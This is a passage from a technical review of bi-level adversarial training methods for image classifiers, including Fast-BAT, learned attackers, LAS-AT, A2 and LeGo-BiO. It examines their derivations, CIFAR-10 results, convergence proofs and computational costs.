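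Only the pixel inside the limit contributes to the second term. If raising a parameter by 0.01 raises that pixel's slope from 0.0008 to 0.0009, the perturbation grows by 4.5 steps instead of 4. The implicit gradient is half a step divided by 0.01, or about 0.196 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Multiplying this by the loss slope of 0.0008 adds about 0.00016 to the full gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so many small contributions can add up.

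Zhang and colleagues make this contribution very small in their experiments. The chain rule gives both terms the same learning rate, but they set α₂/λ to 0.1α₁. With λ at 0.051, α₂ is 0.0051α₁, so the second term has about 0.5% of the weight the chain rule gives it. They describe α₂ as a way to control errors in the second-order part of the update. That is a reasonable precaution, but the method no longer follows the full gradient of the bi-level problem.

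If the attack objective is minus the training loss, the small term that remains has a simpler interpretation. Holding δ\* and $H_{\mathcal{C}}$ fixed,

$$\nabla_{\theta\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}\, H_{\mathcal{C}}\, \nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_{\theta}\big\|H_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}\big\|^2.$$

Fast-BAT's update is then an ordinary gradient step on the training loss plus 0.05 times the squared length of the loss's pixel gradient, counting only pixels inside the limit. In this case the second term penalises steep slopes, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as free of explicit regularisation. The penalty could help prevent catastrophic overfitting, because a one-step attack is more accurate on a flatter surface. In their measurements, Fast-BAT's gradients stayed almost as well aligned as those of the method that penalises misalignment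 directly.

The paper doesn't name the attack objective used in its experiments. The negative of the training loss seems the most likely choice, since the comparison with Fast-AT depends on it and the paper defines no alternative. If so, the Fast-BAT experiments test a different way of solving a zero-sum problem and provide no evidence about the benefit of giving the attacker a separate objective.

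### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. They held out a tenth of the training images to choose the best checkpoint, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives accuracy when the training and test budgets were equal.

| Training method | No attack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | No attack, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Training time in minutes |
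|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% | – |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 20.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% | 121.5 |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT's lead of 1.95 points over gradient alignment is much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points for both methods. Fast-BAT was also faster, at 61.4 seconds an epoch compared with 75.3. Fast-AT took 23.1 seconds and had the highest standard accuracy of all the methods, but Fast-BAT was 3.32 points more robust.

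The robustness advantage of Fast-BAT over gradient alignment fell to 0.82 points at 16/255, but Fast-BAT's standard accuracy was nearly ten points higher. Fast-AT was unstable at this budget, with a standard deviation of 7.27 points in standard accuracy. Two-step PGD almost matched Fast-BAT's standard accuracy but was 3.39 points less robust.

Seven-step PGD remained the most robust method at both budgets, beating Fast-BAT by 1.86 and 4.20 points. Its reported training time is about six times Fast-BAT's and sixteen times Fast-AT's. The number of gradient computations would predict only about four times Fast-AT's, so differences in implementation probably exaggerate the time saving.

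The advantage held on harder datasets. At 8/255, Fast-BAT reached 23.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.82% for gradient alignment. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 17.64% and 16.25%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, Fast-BAT reached 44.64% under PGD, compared with 43.43% for Fast-AT, but had slightly lower standard accuracy. The ImageNet result has no error bars, and Zhang and colleagues point out that catastrophic overfitting is less of a problem at such a small budget.

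They also tested two larger networks on CIFAR-10, where Fast-BAT was again the most robust fast method at both budgets. The comparison with gradient alignment is less fair there, because they kept the penalty strength recommended for PreActResNet-18. On one of the larger networks, gradient alignment's standard accuracy at 16/255 had a standard deviation of 13.65 points across runs, which suggests poor tuning.

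Hidden gradients probably don't explain Fast-BAT's results. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and perturbations copied from undefended networks did less damage than direct attacks. Fast-BAT models trained at 8/255 also kept their advantage when the attacker had twice that budget, scoring 11.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 9.48% for gradient alignment and 7.91% for Fast-AT. All three scores are low, but they show that the gain doesn't depend on the attacker keeping to the training budget.

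### Does the implicit gradient explain the gain?

Fast-BAT differs from Fast-AT in more than the second term. Its attack doesn't use signs, and in the main experiments it chooses z with an extra gradient step, so the attacker effectively takes two steps. Zhang and colleagues don't report the decisive comparison, which would keep this attack and set α₂ to zero.

They did test different values of α₂ at 16/255. PGD accuracy was 21.42% at 0.025α₁, 23.34% at 0.0167α₁, 27.69% at 0.0125α₁ and 20.53% at 0.008α₁. The first three figures are identical to three in a separate test of λ, in which they changed α₂ along with λ, and almost certainly come from the same runs. These figures therefore can't separate the effect of the second term from the effect of the attack's step size, so the drop at the smallest value doesn't establish that the second term is necessary.

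The method is sensitive to that step size. In the test of λ, PGD accuracy rose from 19.02% to 27.69% as 1/λ increased from 500/255 to 2500/255, then fell to 25.32% at 3500/255. A developer would have to tune this setting, and choosing it well improves accuracy by more than Fast-BAT's lead over gradient alignment.

The choice of z matters as much. Zhang and colleagues compared four choices at 16/255:

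| How the method chooses z | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step without the sign | 68.16% | 27.69% |
| Uniformly random point | 43.42% | 21.25% |
| Random corner of the perturbation set | 62.19% | 16.5% |
| One signed step of half the budget | 75.30% | 19.42% |

With a uniformly random z, Fast-BAT did slightly worse than Fast-AT, which had a standard accuracy of 44.15% and a PGD accuracy of 21.83%. This version of Fast-BAT fits the derivation best and includes the implicit gradient, but it also suffered catastrophic overfitting, so the implicit gradient was not enough to prevent it. Each alternative might have done better with its own value of λ, but at these settings Fast-BAT needed the unsigned warm-up step.

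The tests of the Hessian are more reassuring. Including it raised PGD accuracy from 48.83% to 49.13% at 8/255 and from 27.69% to 27.82% at 16/255, but lengthened each epoch from 61.4 to 82.6 seconds. The difference was also small for networks with Softplus and Swish activations, which are smooth where ReLU has a corner. But the second term has such a low weight that even a sizeable error in it might have little effect on accuracy.

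### Is Fast-BAT a bi-level method?

Robey and colleagues call the formulation "pseudo-bilevel". In a bi-level problem, the parameters alone determine the lower-level problem, but here the lower-level objective also depends on a random z. The same parameters can therefore lead to different perturbations.

This objection is correct under a narrow definition, but the problem it raises is easy to fix. The quadratic penalty ensures that the lower-level problem has exactly one solution for any given z, and the defender can minimise the average training loss over random choices of z, just as it already averages over images. Robey and colleagues' other criticism is stronger: the formulation is designed to reproduce Fast-AT's steps and applies only in that setting. Fast-BAT solves its lower-level problem exactly, but that problem is a linear approximation that may not represent the original attack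 well.

The warm-up step causes a more serious difficulty. The derivation holds z fixed while the parameters change, but the best version of Fast-BAT computes z from a gradient that depends on the parameters. Suppose the warm-up starts at δ₀ with step size s, the loss has no curvature in the pixels, and one pixel stays inside the limit throughout. If a(θ) is its slope, the final perturbation is

$$\delta^* = \delta_0 - \Big(s + \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,a(\theta).$$

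Its derivative is −(s + 1/λ) times the derivative of a(θ), but the published formula includes only the 1/λ part. If the two steps are equally large, the formula gives half the correct response. The direction is still right for this pixel, and the factor of two matters little because the experiments use only 0.5% of the second term's derived weight. On a curved loss surface, however, the missing terms could also change the direction.

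Because of the warm-up, the derivation therefore no longer gives an exact gradient, but the rule it gives is still usable. The defender could recover the exact gradient by differentiating through both steps. Freezing z during each update is simpler, but then the defender solves a slightly different problem in every round.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that Fast-BAT approaches a stationary point, where the loss has zero gradient, or a small region around one. The proof assumes that the training objective is smooth and that the error in the gradient estimate is bounded. The region shrinks only if this error does. Unlike the experiments, the proof uses one learning rate for the whole gradient. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful, because a perturbation that grows with a parameter abruptly stops growing when it reaches its limit.

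### Other ways to account for the attacker's response

Unrolling treats the attack's steps as part of the model. The software records each step and then applies the chain rule backwards through all of them. For an attack that takes gradient steps of size α on the training loss, before any projection, the response after step k + 1 is

$$\frac{d\delta_{k+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta} + \alpha\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\nabla_{\delta}\ell_{\text{tr}} + \nabla_{\delta\delta}\ell_{\text{tr}}\,\frac{d\delta_k}{d\theta}\Big).$$

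The first term carries forward the response from earlier steps, including any warm-up. Unrolling differentiates the procedure the attacker actually ran, so it doesn't need an exact solution. Its memory use grows with the number of steps, and signed steps add nothing to the response because the sign function's derivative is zero.

SALT, which Zuo and colleagues published in 2021, uses unrolling in a Stackelberg game. It aims to improve how well language models generalise, so its results aren't direct evidence of robustness in image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues correctly object that the chain rule isn't rigorous where the projection has a corner, but training software already differentiates through ReLU activations, which also have corners.

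A defender can also smooth the corners. Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* by adding a small random slope q to the attack objective. For each q, a pixel reaches its limit at a slightly different parameter value, so averaging over q turns the corner into a gradual bend. Their algorithm, DS-BLO, draws a new q as it runs and adds a second random perturbation to handle gradients that still change too quickly. The group's earlier method, SIGD, used one fixed q and needed stronger assumptions to bound the number of iterations.

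The smoothing changes the defender's objective by at most a constant times the maximum length of q, divided by the lower-level problem's curvature. If the constant is 1, the curvature is 0.051 as in Fast-BAT, and q has length 0.001, the change is at most about 0.02. Khanduri and colleagues prove that DS-BLO reaches an approximate stationary point in about $\epsilon^{-4}\bar\delta^{-1}$ iterations, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the size of an averaged gradient and $\bar\delta$ is the radius over which the average may range. Halving $\epsilon$ takes sixteen times as many iterations, and halving the radius takes twice as many.

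Khanduri and colleagues report that DS-BLO outperformed earlier bi-level methods on adversarial training and was competitive with popular specialised ones. But their proof requires the lower-level problem to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. A deep network's attack objective isn't strongly convex. In their tutorial, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty for bi-level problems. A large enough penalty makes the objective strongly convex, but it also keeps the attacker close to its starting point.

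Penalty methods avoid the implicit gradient altogether. Let V(θ) be the lowest value of the attack objective that any allowed perturbation can reach. The defender chooses both θ and δ, and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta) + \gamma\big(\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta) - V(\theta)\big).$$

The bracket measures how far δ is from being a best attack, and a large γ penalises this gap heavily. The method allows for several equally good attacks, but it chooses the one among them that is best for the defender. Its main difficulty is computing V(θ), which for a deep network requires the same global search that makes adversarial training hard.

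Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level*, point out that on a non-convex problem, a penalty method can also stop where the gap is still large but has almost no slope. In adversarial training, the defender would then have prepared for a weak attack. Khanduri and colleagues add that the conditions these methods aim for may not hold at every local minimum of the original problem, so a method could miss a good solution.

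Jiang and colleagues instead choose a finite set of perturbations in advance and take the best attack among them. They smooth this choice so that it has a gradient, then use it in a penalty method. This method allows the lower-level problem to have any number of peaks. With k perturbations in m dimensions, the error in V(θ) is at most a constant divided by $k^{1/m}$, plus a smoothing error that the defender can make arbitrarily small.

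Halving the first part of that error takes $2^m$ times as many points. This factor is more than $10^{924}$ for a CIFAR-10 attack on all 3,072 pixel values, but two for a rotation attack with a single angle. The method could therefore suit attacks with only a few adjustable settings, although Jiang and colleagues tested it on synthetic problems and on combining several models' predictions, not on adversarial training.

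The table compares what each approach requires. A defender who can't differentiate the attack can still estimate its response using finite differences of the attack's outputs.

| Approach | What the attack problem must look like | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-BAT | A straight-line approximation with a quadratic penalty | Approaches a stationary point, or a region around one, if gradient errors are limited | Mixed second derivatives and tuning of λ, α₂ and z |
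| Unrolling | A procedure whose steps have useful derivatives | Gradient of the finite procedure, except at corners | Memory for every attack step |
| SIGD | Strongly convex, with linear limits | Eventual convergence, or about ε⁻⁴ iterations if the defender's objective is weakly convex | Second derivatives and an accurate attack |
| DS-BLO | Strongly convex, with linear limits | Approximate stationary point of the smoothed problem | Second derivatives and repeated random perturbations |
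| Penalty methods LV-HBA and BLOCC | Convex limits and a computable best value | Conditions for the reformulated problem, in about ε⁻² and ε⁻⁵ iterations | Finding the best attack value |
| Discretisation | Any smooth objective in a few dimensions | Stationary point of an approximate problem | Number of points grows exponentially with dimension |

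## The case for treating the attack as a black box

Suppose a bank hires a security firm to attack its fraud detector. The firm may hand over the transactions that got past the detector without revealing how it found them or what it was trying to maximise. The bank can train on these examples, but it can't use Fast-BAT or most of its alternatives, because they need the attack objective or a record of the attack's steps. LeGo-BiO, a method from 2026, needs only the returned attacks. Several earlier methods had relieved the defender of a smaller decision, how to search for the perturbation.

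### A network that produces the perturbation

PGD starts a new search for every image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, instead trained a neural network to produce the perturbation directly, so that the attack on one image could draw on patterns learned from others. If g is this attacker network and φ its parameters, the two problems are

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,\, x + g_{\phi^*}(x, \nabla_x \ell),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^* \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,\, x + g_{\phi}(x, \nabla_x \ell),\, y)\big].$$

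The attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the defender minimises. Each training round has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean image's pixels.
2. Feed the image and this gradient to the attacker network, whose last layer keeps every output within the budget.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the altered image.
4. Take one gradient step on φ to raise this loss and one on θ to lower it.

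A two-step version feeds the altered image and its new gradient through the same attacker network again. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, where an attack can change each pixel value by up to about 8 levels.

| Training attack | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 62.68% | 23.75% | 22.06% | 1,355 |
| Learned, one step | 62.18% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 623 |
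| Learned, two steps | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 825 |

The learned attackers' large apparent gain in robustness in the table probably comes more from a weak baseline than from the learned attack, although the saving of about half the training time may be real. In a later paper on learned attack settings, the same architecture trained with ordinary PGD, stopped early to avoid robust overfitting, reached 60.89% standard accuracy and 31.69% under 20-step PGD. This model is slightly more robust than the one trained with the two-step learned attacker.

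The gradient input was essential. When the attacker network received only the image, adversarial training produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.53% standard accuracy but only 0.01% accuracy under PGD.

The design of the attacker network mattered too. A CIFAR-10 model trained against a smaller attacker network that also received the gradient had 53.02% accuracy under PGD, but only 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a margin between scores instead of cross-entropy. The model trained against the larger network showed no such gap. Evidently, a defence that learns its attack procedure can still depend on the attack objective.

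Jiang and colleagues also tried a version in which the attacker and defender have separate objectives. The attacker alters an image to make its internal features as different as possible from those of a second, randomly chosen image, while the defender minimises cross-entropy on a modified label. On CIFAR-10, this model kept 73.46% accuracy under 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 61.69% for the same training method with a hand-designed one-step attack.

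Those figures are hard to believe. The best known robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 0.25 points higher, and that model used a larger network and 300 million synthetic images. The hand-designed version also lost 7.5 points when PGD went from 20 steps to 100, which suggests that gradient attacks could not easily maximise its loss. Without an AutoAttack result for either model, the experiment provides little evidence about separate objectives.

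### A network that chooses the attack settings

In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept PGD and trained a "strategy network" to choose its settings for each image. The network could choose a budget from 3 to 15, a step size from 1 to 6, and between 3 and 15 steps.

1. The strategy network takes an image and assigns a probability to every option for each setting.
2. The software draws one combination at random from these probabilities and runs PGD with it.
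3. The defender takes a gradient step to lower the cross-entropy on the altered image.
4. From time to time, the software scores the chosen settings and changes the strategy network so that settings with high scores become more likely.

The fourth step uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule that needs only the score. Ordinary gradients wouldn't work because a choice such as whether to take seven or eight steps has no derivative.

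The score has three parts. Let δ be the perturbation that PGD found with the chosen settings, and let θ′ be the defender's parameters after one gradient step on it. With δ′ for the perturbation that a standard ten-step PGD attack finds against the updated model, the score is

$$\ell(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;-\; 2\,\ell(\theta', x+\delta', y) \;-\; 4\,\ell(\theta', x, y).$$

The first term rewards settings that raise the defender's current loss, as in min-max training. The other two reward settings that leave the updated model more robust and more accurate on clean images. The game is not zero-sum, because the strategy network's objective rises when the defender improves. PGD still maximises cross-entropy, whatever its settings.

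An experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the two changes. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 53.15% with fixed settings, 53.88% when the strategy network maximised only the shared loss, and 54.29% when it maximised all three terms. Under AutoAttack, the two extra terms raised accuracy from 49.06% to 49.89%. Departing from the shared loss therefore raised accuracy by less than one percentage point under either attack, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures.

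The strategy network also changes the perturbation set. Late in training it mostly chose large budgets, so the defender trained on larger perturbations than the test budget of 8 allows. This could account for some of the gain, but is unlikely to account for all of it, because a random search over the same ranges gave less robust models.

The cost is moderate. Training took 365 minutes with the chosen update schedule, compared with 261 for ordinary PGD training.

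### A search over attack operations

In *A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the defender's software assembles the attack. At each step, the automated attacker chooses one of seven operations and blends five step sizes. The operations are signed and unsigned gradient steps, versions of both with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and doing nothing. A ten-step attack has 7¹⁰ possible sequences of operations, or about 282 million.

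The attacker scores the options using the current pixel gradient, so different images can receive different attacks. After every defender update, one gradient step adjusts these scores to raise the cross-entropy. The choice of operation is all-or-nothing, so the software replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Both levels again use the same loss.

The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10, both using WideResNet-34-10. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. AWP training perturbs the model's weights as well as the images.

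| Base method | Jia and colleagues: base | With learned settings | Xu and colleagues: base | With searched operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.69% | 53.58% | 47.04% | 48.36% |
| TRADES | 53.40% | 54.15% | 53.08% | 55.03% |
| MART | 51.10% | – | 51.10% | 52.38% |
| AWP | 53.90% | 55.52% | 54.04% | 54.86% |

The gains appear in every row and range from 0.75 to 1.95 points, but the other three rows are better evidence than the one with the 47.04% baseline, which is doubtful. That baseline equals the figure originally published for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which AutoAttack lowers to 44.04%, and the standard accuracy beside it is also that network's. In addition, the model that Xu and colleagues trained with their search on top of plain PGD is 3.3 points less robust than the ordinary PGD model in the second column.

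The searched attack is only slightly stronger than PGD. Against four published models, 20 steps of it left accuracy 0.04 to 0.15 points lower than 100 steps of PGD did. But it takes much less computation, and adding it to AWP lengthened each epoch only from 920 to 970 seconds.

Training with the search did not stop robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a smaller network trained this way reached a best accuracy of 28.14% under PGD, which fell to 20.28% by the end of training. With ordinary PGD training, the same network's accuracy fell from 27.22% to 20.82%.

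With all three approaches, the defender does not have to set the number and size of the attack's steps by hand. They still use the defender's loss as the attack objective, except for the feature-based variant and the two extra terms in the strategy network's score. Xu and colleagues list a search over attack losses as future work.

### What LeGo-BiO needs from the attacker

*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) assumes that the defender knows neither the attack's objective nor its search procedure. The defender can only submit a model and receive a perturbation for each image.

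Ordinary adversarial training already works when the attack is a black box, because its parameter update doesn't use the attack objective. But the defender can't calculate the second term of the full gradient, which accounts for how the attack would change if the model changed. LeGo-BiO estimates that term.

Treating the attack as a black box requires the attacker's responses to many slightly different models. The defender can get these if the attacker is software that the defender can run but not inspect, but real spammers won't tell an email provider how they would rewrite their messages for each of a million hypothetical filters.

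### Estimating the response one parameter at a time

For parameter $j$, LeGo-BiO compares the attacker's responses to two models that differ only in that parameter. Here $\bar\delta(\theta)$ is the perturbation that the attacker returns for parameters $\theta$, and $\theta_{t-1}$ and $\theta_t$ are the defender's previous and current parameters.

1. Get the attacker's perturbation for the previous model.
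2. Change only parameter j of the previous model to its current value, and call the result $\tilde\theta^{(j)}$.
3. Get the attacker's perturbation for this modified model.
4. Divide the difference between the two perturbations by $s_j$, the difference between the parameter's previous and current values.
5. Combine this slope with the defender's own gradients, and update parameter j.

The estimate in the fifth step is

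$$h_j = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{tr}}}{\partial \theta_j}\big(\tilde\theta^{(j)}, \bar\delta(\tilde\theta^{(j)})\big) + \frac{\bar\delta(\theta_{t-1}) - \bar\delta(\tilde\theta^{(j)})}{s_j} \cdot \nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{tr}}\big(\tilde\theta^{(j)}, \bar\delta(\tilde\theta^{(j)})\big),$$

and the update is $\theta_{t+1,j} = \theta_{t,j} - \alpha h_j$. The first part is the direct term. The second multiplies the measured response by the training loss's sensitivity to the perturbation.

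In the earlier one-parameter example, the defender's loss was 1 + θ + δ, and the attacker chose δ = −2θ. Suppose the defender moves θ from 0.2 to 0.1. The attacker returns −0.4 for the first value and −0.2 for the second, so the measured slope of δ with respect to θ is (−0.4 + 0.2)/0.1 = −2. The loss rises by 1 for each unit of θ or δ, so its estimated total slope is 1 − 2 = −1. This is the true slope, and the defender found it without knowing the attacker's rule.

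Changing all the parameters at once would take only one extra query, but it would mix their effects. If two parameters each rise by 0.1 and a pixel's perturbation grows by 0.3, its slopes with respect to the two parameters must add up to 3, but they could be 1 and 2, or 3 and 0. Changing the first parameter alone shows its slope, and subtracting that from 3 gives the other.

The defender could also ignore the structure of the problem and measure how the training loss changes from one model to the next. Qiu and colleagues object that this discards gradients the defender can compute exactly. In their test on handwritten digits, LeGo-BiO reached a lower training loss than a method that uses only function values.

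### The convergence proof

Qiu and colleagues prove that LeGo-BiO converges under four assumptions:

- The defender's full gradient changes gradually, and the training loss has limited sensitivity to the perturbation.
- Each model has exactly one best perturbation, which varies smoothly with the parameters. The distance of any perturbation from the best one is at most a constant times the length of the attack objective's gradient there.
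- The returned perturbation is within a distance $e_t$ of the best one in round t. Its slope with respect to the parameters is bounded and changes gradually.
- If the defender uses batches of data, the random errors in its gradients and in the measured response have limited variance.

The defender doesn't need to know any of the constants. With n parameters, a suitable fixed learning rate α and no random errors, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds satisfies

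$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 = O\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha T}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{n}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e_{t+1}^2\Big).$$

If the attacker's squared error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, the whole expression falls in proportion to $1/T$. With random errors and a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Both rates match the best known rates for methods that require a strongly convex attack problem and access to its derivatives, but only when counted in rounds, because one round of LeGo-BiO uses far more attacks than one round of those methods.

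If the attacker's error stays at a constant e, more training can't bring the proof's guarantee below a floor of 4nL²e², where n is the number of network parameters and L measures how quickly the full gradient changes. The network in the CIFAR-10 test has 11,172,170 parameters. If L is 1, a floor of 0.01 requires an e of about 0.000015, while perturbations in that test can have a Euclidean length of up to 2.17. A fixed number of PGD steps is very unlikely to be that accurate. The true floor is probably lower, and may be far lower, because the proof bounds the error in each of the gradient's n components by the error in the whole gradient.

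In another respect, the proof is too optimistic, because it assumes that an attacker whose perturbations are nearly right also responds nearly correctly to changes in the model. LeGo-BiO relies on how the perturbations respond to small changes in the model. The proof assumes that the slope of this response changes gradually, which rules out responses that move in steps, like the reading of a thermometer that shows only whole degrees. But a smooth response can still have a larger error in its slope than in its value.

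The second assumption doesn't fit attacks on deep networks either. It allows the attack objective to be non-convex, but its only flat point must be the best perturbation, which rules out lower peaks. Mądry and colleagues' restarts of PGD suggest that a real attack objective has many peaks of nearly equal height. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues extend the result to objectives with several best perturbations, provided the attacker keeps following one that moves smoothly. PGD may jump between them if it starts from a new random point each time.

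The theory also leaves out the perturbation budget. One step of the proof requires the attack objective to have zero gradient at the best perturbation. This may not hold for pixels already changed by the maximum amount the budget allows, so the proof would need a different argument for them.

### The CIFAR-10 test

Qiu and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 10/255 and measured robust accuracy at the same budget, using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts.

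| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| Fast-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| Fast-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 71.40% | 36.44% |

LeGo-BiO's standard accuracy is 1.14 points higher than Fast-BAT's, and its robust accuracy is 0.76 points lower. Without error bars, it is best to treat the two methods as equal. LeGo-BiO's 6.52-point lead over Fast-AT in robust accuracy is too large to be explained by chance alone. It might partly reflect the learning rates, which were constant for the three baselines but rose and fell for LeGo-BiO.

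The hidden attack was PGD maximising cross-entropy, the defender's own loss, and the final test also used PGD. LeGo-BiO didn't use the attack's objective, but the result would be more impressive if that objective weren't the most familiar one in the field. The experiment shows that the defender can do without the formula for a standard attack, but it didn't test an attack with a different aim.

LeGo-BiO can also help least when the attacker and defender share a loss. The second term of the full gradient vanishes when the attacker exactly maximises the defender's loss, so a good PGD attack should leave little for the method to estimate. The second term would matter more against a hidden attacker with a separate objective, such as making the model output the label "gibbon" and no other.

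The experiment doesn't include the most useful comparison, which would be with ordinary PGD training. In that method, the defender trains on the same returned perturbations but leaves out the second term. Zhang and colleagues found seven-step PGD training more robust than Fast-BAT, whereas LeGo-BiO, which also trained on PGD attacks, was slightly less robust than Fast-BAT. The LeGo-BiO paper doesn't give the number of steps in its training attack, so ordinary PGD training with that attack might have done just as well or better.

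Success against a hidden attacker would not make the model robust to every attacker. Unlike exact min-max training, LeGo-BiO prepares the defender only for the perturbations that one attacker returns. If that attacker only targets "gibbon", the model may still be easy to push towards "bear".

### Eleven million attacks for one update

A full round of LeGo-BiO requires one attack for the previous model and one for each parameter. For the network in the CIFAR-10 test, this comes to 11,172,171 attacks. Even if an attack on a whole batch took a hundredth of a second, one update would take 31 hours. An epoch with batches of 128 images has 391 updates and would take well over a year. Qiu and colleagues ran the experiment on an Nvidia H200 graphics processor and don't report how long it took.

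They cannot have run the full published algorithm on this network in any reasonable time, and neither the main text nor the appendices explain what they did instead. One appendix recommends the full method for problems with a moderate number of upper-level variables, such as hyperparameters. For large networks, it suggests measuring the response to a few randomly chosen parameters in each round, or to whole blocks or layers at once. It leaves these shortcuts, and the separate convergence analysis they would need, to future work. It also proposes running the attacks in parallel, which shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the computation.

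The shortcut affects how we should interpret the results. If the software measures the response to 100 random parameters per update, it would need about 111,700 updates, or 286 epochs, to make as many measurements as the network has parameters. If the remaining parameters received no update, the network would hardly train. If they received only the direct term, more than 99.999% of the parameters in each update would get ordinary adversarial training, and the accuracy in the table would be very weak evidence about the response estimate.

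The method suits another of the paper's experiments much better. There, the upper level has only two variables, which set how much weight a language model's fine-tuning gives to preferred and rejected answers. Each round needs three runs of the fine-tuning procedure. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss close to that of methods with full access to the lower-level objective.

### Does PGD respond smoothly?

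Qiu and colleagues say that their smoothness assumption holds when the attacker runs a fixed number of smooth steps. But the usual version of PGD takes signed steps, like Fast-AT's, which aren't smooth. A small change to one parameter normally leaves the perturbation unchanged but occasionally makes a pixel's value jump.

With a step size of 2/255 and a parameter change of 0.0001, the measured slope is 0 if no sign flips. If the sign in the last step flips, the pixel moves by 4/255, or about 0.0157, and the measured slope is about 157. If this happened once in a thousand measurements, the average slope would be a sensible 0.157, but no single measurement would be close to it. Averaging over many images or random starting points would help, but it would require running even more attacks.

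Random starts can also distort the slope estimate. If the attacker begins from a new random point each time, two queries can return different perturbations even when the model is identical. Dividing that difference by a tiny parameter change produces a very large false slope. The proof avoids this by using the same random data for both queries, although the published formula allows the data to differ. A defender can't enforce this condition without controlling the attacker's random numbers.

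A version of PGD without signs would respond more gradually, but it would still have corners where a pixel reaches its limit, and the gradients of a ReLU network jump as the parameters change. Qiu and colleagues don't state which version they used. They point out that the assumption only has to hold near the models the defender visits, but with thousands of pixels and millions of parameters, some of these jumps will occur in almost every round.

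The evidence for the estimator is stronger when the lower-level problem is smooth. In the test on handwritten digits, the upper level learned how to represent the images and the lower level trained a small classifier on those representations. LeGo-BiO reached similar test accuracy whether the hidden solver was stochastic gradient descent, Adam or a SciPy routine. Less accurate solvers slowed training but hardly changed the final loss. Training this kind of classifier is a convex problem with no perturbation budget, so it has none of the jumps that affect PGD.

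## Whether separate objectives explain the gains

BETA-AT is the method most likely to owe its gains to separate objectives, because its networks stayed robust until the end of training while those trained with the other methods deteriorated. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of improper surrogate losses, and that a correct formulation is enough to solve it. But if cross-entropy attacks cause robust overfitting, every method that keeps them should overfit, and several don't.

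### The size of the fall

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked test accuracy throughout training. Accuracy on test images attacked with ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after they first cut the learning rate at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

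| Dataset | Budget | Best accuracy under PGD | Final accuracy under PGD | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker more when there are more classes, so the large fall on ImageNet fits Robey and colleagues' explanation. But the fall was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The fall on CIFAR-10 was also only 2.7 points when the budget limited the perturbation's Euclidean size, with the loss and classes unchanged.

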